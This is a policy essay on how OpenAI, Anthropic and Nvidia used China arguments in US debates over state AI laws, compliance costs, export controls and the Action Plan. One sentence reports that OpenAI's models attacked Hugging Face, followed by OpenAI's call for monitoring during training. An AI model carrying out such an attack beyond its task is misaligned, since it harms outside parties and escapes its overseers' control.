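Lehane's figure came from a tracker kept by the consulting firm MultiState, which defines "AI-related" very broadly. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the count includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition and study committees, as well as budget items to attract AI investment. Some of the 781 bills were therefore meant to help the industry.

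Few of the AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 became law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills introduced and 144 enacted over the full year. Of the 136 laws it had analyzed by November, 110 put no mandate on private developers or on businesses that use AI, and almost half dealt with deepfakes. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that government use of AI was the most common theme among the bills.

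Lehane had also complained that some bills copied the European Union's approach. Several states did consider broad rules, similar to the EU's law, against discrimination by AI systems, but none enacted them in 2025. Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that came closest to becoming law, and Colorado delayed its existing law.

Narrower counts give a better idea of how many bills a developer had to worry about. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) included only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the bills behind the "1,000" figure and wrote in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* that he would be surprised if more than about 40 a year mattered for frontier development. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, also thought that only a few dozen were substantive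 regulation, according to Consumer Federation of America (2025).

| What the count covers, 2025 | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-related bills (MultiState) | 1,208 | 144 |
| Bills that could affect private development or use of AI (Future of Privacy Forum) | 210 | 20 |
| Bills that matter for frontier development (Adler's upper estimate) | About 40 | Two frontier safety laws: SB 53 and the RAISE Act |

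OpenAI asked for relief from the kind of bill in the last row, but supported its request with the count of bills in the first row. By Adler's estimate, that larger number overstates the problem about thirtyfold.

The trend does support OpenAI's argument. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) had counted 1,561 bills by March 2026. About 50 of those would concern frontier models if the share stayed the same.

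### What compliance costs

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The law does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

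An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder version in December 2025 and announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Legislators amended the law the following March. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that they had copied the act's framework requirements from California's law. The amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

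The best available estimate of the cost comes from a critic of RAISE. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used several language models to estimate how long a frontier company would need to comply with the original version of RAISE, before it was amended. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. At $300 an hour, that comes to between $321,000 and $843,000. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover.

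Language models are an odd source for such an estimate, and the estimated hours don't include fines, lawsuits or changes in how engineers work. But even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would still be trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted the state to require tighter cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

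The request may well be wise, but rules of that kind would slow frontier research far more than publishing a framework does. A state would impose them, and would have the same difficulty enforcing them against Chinese companies. Either OpenAI no longer believes that such rules give China an important advantage, or it thinks safety is worth giving China that advantage. Either position is reasonable but hard to reconcile with its letter to Newsom a year earlier.

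### Do the laws reach Chinese developers?

Neither SB 53 nor RAISE exempts foreign companies. RAISE applies to frontier developers that make their models available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As written, the law gives a Chinese company that sells there the same duties as an American one.

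Whether the laws cover a model depends more on its size than on its developer's nationality. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) confirms that the count includes later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters a model uses at one time, multiplied by the number of tokens it is trained on. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so an American model of that size would also be exempt.

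CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that only three models had exceeded the threshold by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. So the laws do apply mainly to American companies, largely because those companies train the biggest models.

Legislators could have written these laws differently. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, but the state dropped that clause. A pending Michigan bill uses a similar cost threshold. CSIS thinks the clause and the Michigan bill were both aimed at models like DeepSeek's R1. A lower threshold would treat DeepSeek and OpenAI more equally, but it would also cover smaller American developers.

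Lehane was right about enforcement. California's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from DeepSeek, whose business is in China. Alibaba would be an easier target, because its revenue is far above $500 million and its shares trade in New York. Enforcement is hardest when anyone can download the model. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies which only host or use other developers' models are not frontier developers under RAISE. An American cloud company could therefore offer a large Chinese model to customers in New York, and if the Chinese developer ignored the law, nobody would publish a safety framework for the model.

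That is arbitrage, but on a small scale. The Chinese developer saves perhaps one employee's time, which is unlikely to determine whether a customer chooses its model.

The argument also depends on Chinese developers facing less regulation overall. But at home they need official approval before offering a chatbot to the public, which California and New York don't require. China's rules don't apply to models released only abroad, so a Chinese company may face fewer rules in the American market, but it also has to satisfy regulators in China, its largest market, which American companies mostly don't serve.

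### Can many light laws make a heavy one?

A defender of OpenAI can accept all this and still worry about the combined burden of differing state laws. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Illinois has approved a bill, SB 315, that requires outside audits, and Virginia and Connecticut have adopted a system of independent verification organizations. Developers must keep track of each change and plan for bills that may never pass. S&P Global reported in 2025 that the growing number of state rules was worrying smaller technology companies. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* says that AI legislation could cost the economy billions, though it calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable".

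For frontier developers, the worry is still mostly about the future. CSIS found that state bills on frontier models tend to lose their most controversial provisions and become more alike as they advance. A company can often satisfy several states by following the strictest state's rules. For example, it could report every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are at risk. The small companies that worry most are exempt from the main duties in California and New York.

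The patchwork of state laws is a bigger problem for businesses that *use* AI, such as a hospital chain that must follow different rules on chatbots and insurance decisions in each state. The China argument is most plausible here, because Beijing's AI Plus policy aims to spread AI through the economy. If conflicting rules slow adoption by American hospitals and banks, the United States could lose ground to China in adoption even with better models. But a hospital in Illinois has the same duties whether it uses GPT or Qwen, so these rules give Chinese developers no edge in the American market. OpenAI's March 2025 request for preemption also didn't cover these rules, since it was limited to rules on frontier model security.

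The delay that frontier laws cause is probably a better measure of their effect than their financial cost. The American lead was six to nine months in the summer of 2026, so a rule that delayed every new model by three months would matter a great deal. RAISE lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, so the report need not delay the release. A compulsory audit could delay a release if the developer had to finish the audit first and there were too few auditors. Supporters of preemption would have a stronger case if they cited provisions like that instead of the 781 bills.

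## Commercial interest, consistency and influence on policy

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all had a financial interest in the China policies they discussed with Washington. Critics have emphasized this interest, as in the "neo-mercantilist" charge against OpenAI and Chinese commentators' account of Amodei's motives. But a company has the same motive to give a profitable warning whether the warning is true or false, so the motive alone can't show which is the case.

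A company's commercial motive matters most when others can't check its claims. Anyone can download R1 and repeat Cisco's test, so it makes little difference that OpenAI benefited from citing it. Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the account data behind its distillation charges, so its commercial interest is a good reason to want confirmation. Commercial interest can also affect which true facts a company mentions. OpenAI cited Cisco's test without adding that its own GPT-4o had also done badly on it.

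A claim that costs the speaker money deserves some extra credit, but only as evidence of sincerity. Sincere people are often wrong.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stood to gain

OpenAI sells access to its models, while DeepSeek gives its models away. A broad ban on Chinese models in allied data centers would therefore have protected OpenAI from some very cheap competition. Altman later acknowledged that Chinese open models had influenced OpenAI's decision to release open-weight models of its own in August 2025, according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge*. He had told a Beijing conference two years earlier that OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models, so Chinese competition may have helped push the company to carry out an existing plan.

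Copyright was a more urgent problem. Several news organizations, among them The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, were suing OpenAI when it called fair use a matter of national security (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic also faced copyright suits, and later paid $1.5 billion to settle one over pirated books, but it did not ask for help with copyright in its Action Plan submission.

Both companies wanted to sell more to the government. OpenAI proposed a faster route through federal security approval, with criteria that could include US incorporation and having developed a model that ranks in the top 20 on a recognized test. OpenAI would easily meet these criteria, but they would exclude a small American company that builds its product on someone else's model. OpenAI also wanted agencies to buy directly from frontier labs, "not just their legacy IT providers", and to pay for custom national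 security models that might have no commercial market.

Anthropic asked the administration to find "every instance" in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to the work. Clark returned to the idea in his answers to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asking Congress to let agencies approve whole families of models at once, buy directly from AI labs and budget for AI services separately from hardware. He said all 18 intelligence agencies were already using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers. The proposed reforms may be sensible, and a representative had asked Clark about the subject, but they would also have made Claude easier to sell.

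Anthropic's commercial interest in chip controls is less direct. The controls weaken possible rivals and may leave more chips for American buyers. But Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). If so, the controls protected very little of its revenue then, though they could protect more as Chinese models improve.

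Distillation is a more obvious commercial grievance. Shultz calls it a commercial concern, not the national security threat Amodei describes. It could easily be both, since customers can leave Anthropic for a copied model and an army can obtain the same model.

### What Anthropic gave up

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other unsupported regions. The rule applied "regardless of where they operate", as RTÉ reported, so it covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic warned that such customers could use Claude to build things that would ultimately serve hostile militaries and intelligence services.

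An Anthropic executive estimated that the company's ban on sales to Chinese-owned firms would cost it in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic had just announced annualized revenue of more than $5 billion. If the executive meant $100 million to $300 million a year, the ban cost up to 6% of that revenue. Hughes (2025) reported in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* that the company also expected to lose some business to rivals. In a 2026 statement, Anthropic raised its estimate to several hundred million dollars (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Cuts Off CCP-Linked Firms From Claude AI*).

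The real sacrifice was probably smaller, at least at first. The Financial Times found that Ant Financial, an affiliate of Alibaba, and other Chinese companies had still reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud providers, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic then moved to close these routes. The ban also benefited Anthropic by removing some customers who might have been copying its product, and it may have helped the company's standing with the Pentagon. Chhabra later suggested that Congress consider a similar restriction for the whole industry, which would also stop rivals from picking up the customers Anthropic had dropped.

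Still, Anthropic turned away paying customers when no law required it to. This is fairly good evidence that its leaders believe what they say about China.

OpenAI's absence from the Chinese market is weaker evidence, because it gave up less by staying out. It does not offer ChatGPT in China, but Zheng pointed out in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety* that Chinese data and censorship rules had long shut out Western internet companies.

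Anthropic's warnings about AI in general may have hurt it more than the ban did. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company briefly had to disable them (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)). Critics said Anthropic had brought this on itself. A Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) found that 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and Altman. In March 2025 Anthropic had also asked the government for export restrictions on "certain model weights", though presumably not to cut off its own foreign customers.

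The episode could also have helped Chinese developers. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quoted Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who said foreign buyers could no longer rule out Washington cutting off their access to future models. He called this "a big advantage to open models", and many of the best open models are Chinese. Anthropic did not choose this disadvantage, so it is weaker evidence about the company's sincerity than the ban is. But it is evidence against the theory that warning about dangerous AI is simply good advertising.

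### Nvidia's larger stake

By Clark's figures, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, dozens of times what Anthropic said its ban would cost. When Washington began to require licenses for the H20 that April, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. OODA Loop's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won't hold back* recounts Huang's repeated statements that the controls have failed and are holding back American leadership. This view is also the one that would earn Nvidia the most, and Nvidia has never made a sacrifice for it comparable to Anthropic's.

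Huang's claims should be judged by the same standard as Amodei's. Nvidia's commercial interest is no reason to doubt that the H20 was legal to sell, since anyone could check that against the rules. Huang's forecast that controls will strengthen Huawei in the long run warrants caution, because nobody can check it yet and Nvidia gains if officials believe it now.

Huang told Patel that China already had enough computing power for the things Americans feared. The $16 billion in chip orders is also evidence against this claim, since companies don't usually order that many chips unless they need them. However, some of these buyers may have been stockpiling before an expected ban.

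The government also has a financial interest, because it takes a share of these sales. On $16 billion in sales, its share would be $2.4 billion for H20 chips (15%) or $4 billion for H200 chips (25%). Officials therefore now have a budgetary reason to decide that a chip is safe enough to sell.

### Did the companies tell everyone the same thing?

In June 2023, Altman spoke by video link to a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit supported by China's science ministry and Beijing's city government. He said that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", praised China's AI talent, and said that making advanced AI safe "requires the best minds from around the world". In July 2024, he told American readers that there was no third option besides a democratic AI and an authoritarian one.

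Altman's emphasis changed over time more than between audiences, so it would be unfair to conclude that he told the Chinese one thing and Americans another. He gave the speech on a world tour promoting AI governance everywhere, and ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* reports that people from Anthropic and Nvidia also spoke at the conference. One can also admire Chinese researchers and fear their government, as Amodei does. The release of R1 can't explain the change in emphasis, because the op-ed came first.

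Sam Altman's position on chips is harder to defend. OpenAI's March 2025 submission called for "strict export controls" on China and suggested extending them. In August, Altman told reporters that he was worried about China but doubted that controls would work, saying, "My instinct is that doesn't work." He thought Washington might restrict the wrong thing, and that China might build its own factories or find other workarounds. He may have had good reason to change his view. But by then the White House had reversed its policy on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and his August comments were closer to the new policy than OpenAI's submission was.

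Similarly, in September 2026 OpenAI released its proposals for international AI standards just after a round of talks between American and Chinese officials, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. Three days later, Altman was on the guest list for Trump's state dinner for Xi (Wang (2026), in *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders*). OpenAI talked about beating China or working with it when the administration was doing the same. Its language is therefore a poor guide to what has changed in Beijing, though either message could be true.

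Anthropic has been more consistent. It gave customers the same reason for the September 2025 ban that it gave senators in December, and Amodei was still calling himself a hawk on China in the month of Xi's visit. Nvidia has also been consistent, though it emphasizes different points to different audiences. Huang told investors in May 2025 that a $50 billion Chinese market was now effectively closed to American companies. With Congress, he talks more about American leadership.

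### How far behind is China?

Anthropic's estimates of the American lead can be compared over time, as long as one keeps track of what each was measuring.

| Date and speaker | Setting | Estimate | What it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Amodei | Essay on chip controls | 7–10 months | DeepSeek's V3 and older American models that performed about as well |
| September 2025, Clark | Answers to the House committee | 18 months, cut to 6 | American and Chinese developers, before and after R1 |
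| September 2025, Clark | The same answers | About 6 months | R1-0528 and the best American models, in most areas tested |
| May 2026, Anthropic | *2028* | "At least several months" | The best American and Chinese models |
| Summer 2026, Chhabra | Podcast | 6–9 months | American and Chinese developers |

These figures agree quite well, apart from Clark's 18 months. TBPN Digest also reports that Amodei claimed a lead of "many years" at Davos, which would contradict all of them, but he was probably talking about chipmaking equipment.

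Clark's 18-month figure is hard to reconcile with what Amodei wrote nearest the time. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and found R1 "much less interesting". DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024, a month before R1. If V3 was only 7 to 10 months behind, R1 can't have cut the lead from 18 months to 6 on the same measure. Clark didn't explain his figure, but he may have been counting from before V3, or measuring something else, such as reasoning ability or the national security skills his colleagues had tested. He also called the narrowing temporary, but in the next paragraph he put the May update of R1 about six months behind, so by his own estimate the lead had not recovered.

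Each man stressed what suited his argument. Clark was asking Congress to keep chips from DeepSeek, and a sudden loss of 12 months made the request sound urgent. Amodei was arguing that R1 had not discredited the chip controls, and wrote that many claims about the threat to American AI leadership were "greatly overstated".

Amodei also made a correction that went against his own interest. He had said in interviews that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s, which it could only have obtained by smuggling. He explained in a footnote that the reported chips were a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, many of them sold legally.

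### What the Action Plan adopted

The US government published its *2025 AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, four months after the companies filed their comments. Anthropic said the same day that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its own.

| What the companies asked for | What the plan recommended |
|---|---|
| Test foreign models for back doors and malign influence (OpenAI); test any powerful model, foreign or domestic (Anthropic) | CAISI to test American and foreign models for security risks, and Chinese models for party talking points |
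| Ban Chinese chips and some Chinese models in allied data centers (OpenAI) | No such ban, but keep adversaries' technology out of *American* AI infrastructure |
| Control the H20 (Anthropic) | Nothing on the H20 |
| Act against smuggling through agreements with high-risk countries and more enforcement money (Anthropic) | Chip location checks, more monitoring abroad and pressure on allies to match American controls |
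| Extend controls to components used in making advanced chips (OpenAI) | New controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines |
| Override state rules on frontier model security (OpenAI) | Consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal AI funds, but respect "prudent" state laws |
| Protect fair use of training data (OpenAI) | Nothing on copyright |
| Buy more AI for the government, faster (both) | Access to frontier models for every federal employee who could benefit, and a shared purchasing system |
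| Exempt AI infrastructure from some environmental reviews (OpenAI) | New exemptions for data centers |

The wording matches most closely on testing. OpenAI wanted the government to evaluate foreign models "for the potential for back doors or malign influence". The plan directed CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" and "the possibility of backdoors". The White House may have drawn on OpenAI's submission, but "malign influence" is a stock phrase in national security circles, and back doors had been a standard worry about Chinese technology since the dispute over Huawei.

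The other matches are even weaker evidence of influence. The White House had thousands of other comments to draw on, and Just Security lists several Washington think tanks among the respondents, including some that had argued for chip controls for years. The administration had also begun to loosen environmental reviews before the plan appeared. The companies also knew what the administration wanted. OpenAI opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's executive order and endorsed several solutions "already proposed by this Administration". When a company recommends what officials already want to do, the two documents will match even if the recommendation has no influence.

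The companies' failures are more informative than their successes, because faster federal purchasing and tests of Chinese models had few powerful American opponents. Nvidia wanted to sell the H20, state governments wanted to keep their laws, and publishers and authors wanted to be paid. On those three subjects, the plan gave the companies little or nothing, despite their claims about China. Trump said in a speech that AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted works, according to *How the White House's action plan aims to build AI leadership*, but the plan doesn't propose this. Congress also later declined to preempt the state laws.

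Lobbying disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying much harder to influence Washington in 2024, but not how much of that effort concerned China. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying that year, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. American law requires companies to list the issues they lobbied on, but not to divide the spending among them or report what they told officials.

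### Chip sales the warnings did not stop

According to TRT World's *What's Trump’s AI action plan*, the July 2025 decision to let H20 sales to China resume drew rare public criticism from Trump's fellow Republicans.

Anthropic objected on technical grounds. Huawei made chips with more raw processing power than the H20, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's fast memory, which suits it to reasoning models, and Huawei was struggling to produce enough chips. In September Clark added a comparison from the advocacy group ARI, in which the H20 was about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C at running models and 20% faster than the H100, which the government still banned. Anthropic also answered Huang directly, writing that American chip sales "will not divert the Chinese Communist Party from its quest for self-reliance".

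This advocacy did not stop the US government from allowing exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then approving the much stronger H200. Amodei's comparison of such sales to arming North Korea did not change the policy either.

Officials accepted the companies' description of China as a rival and Anthropic's view of the danger, but they sided with Nvidia on how to respond. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 decision by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology, which is Huang's argument. Persuading officials that China is a threat was therefore not enough to get the controls.

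The sales have not gone as either company expected. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, September 2026) reported that the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not selling. Beijing may be part of the reason, since it had already told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. If Beijing is blocking the chips, it is enforcing something like Anthropic's preferred policy for its own reasons.

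### The remote-access rule

Anthropic had more success with overseas data centers. Its paper *2028* cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The training was legal because the export rules covered the sale of chips but not their use over a network. Anthropic asked Washington to close this gap.

The US government largely granted the request six months later. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is better evidence of influence than anything in the Action Plan, because it followed a specific request. But it doesn't prove influence, since members of Congress had been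 interested in the problem since at least January, and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July had given officials another reason to act.

The rule could greatly benefit Anthropic and OpenAI. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Anthropic said it wanted such a delay for security reasons, but the delay would also halve the number of new models from a competitor that gives its work away.
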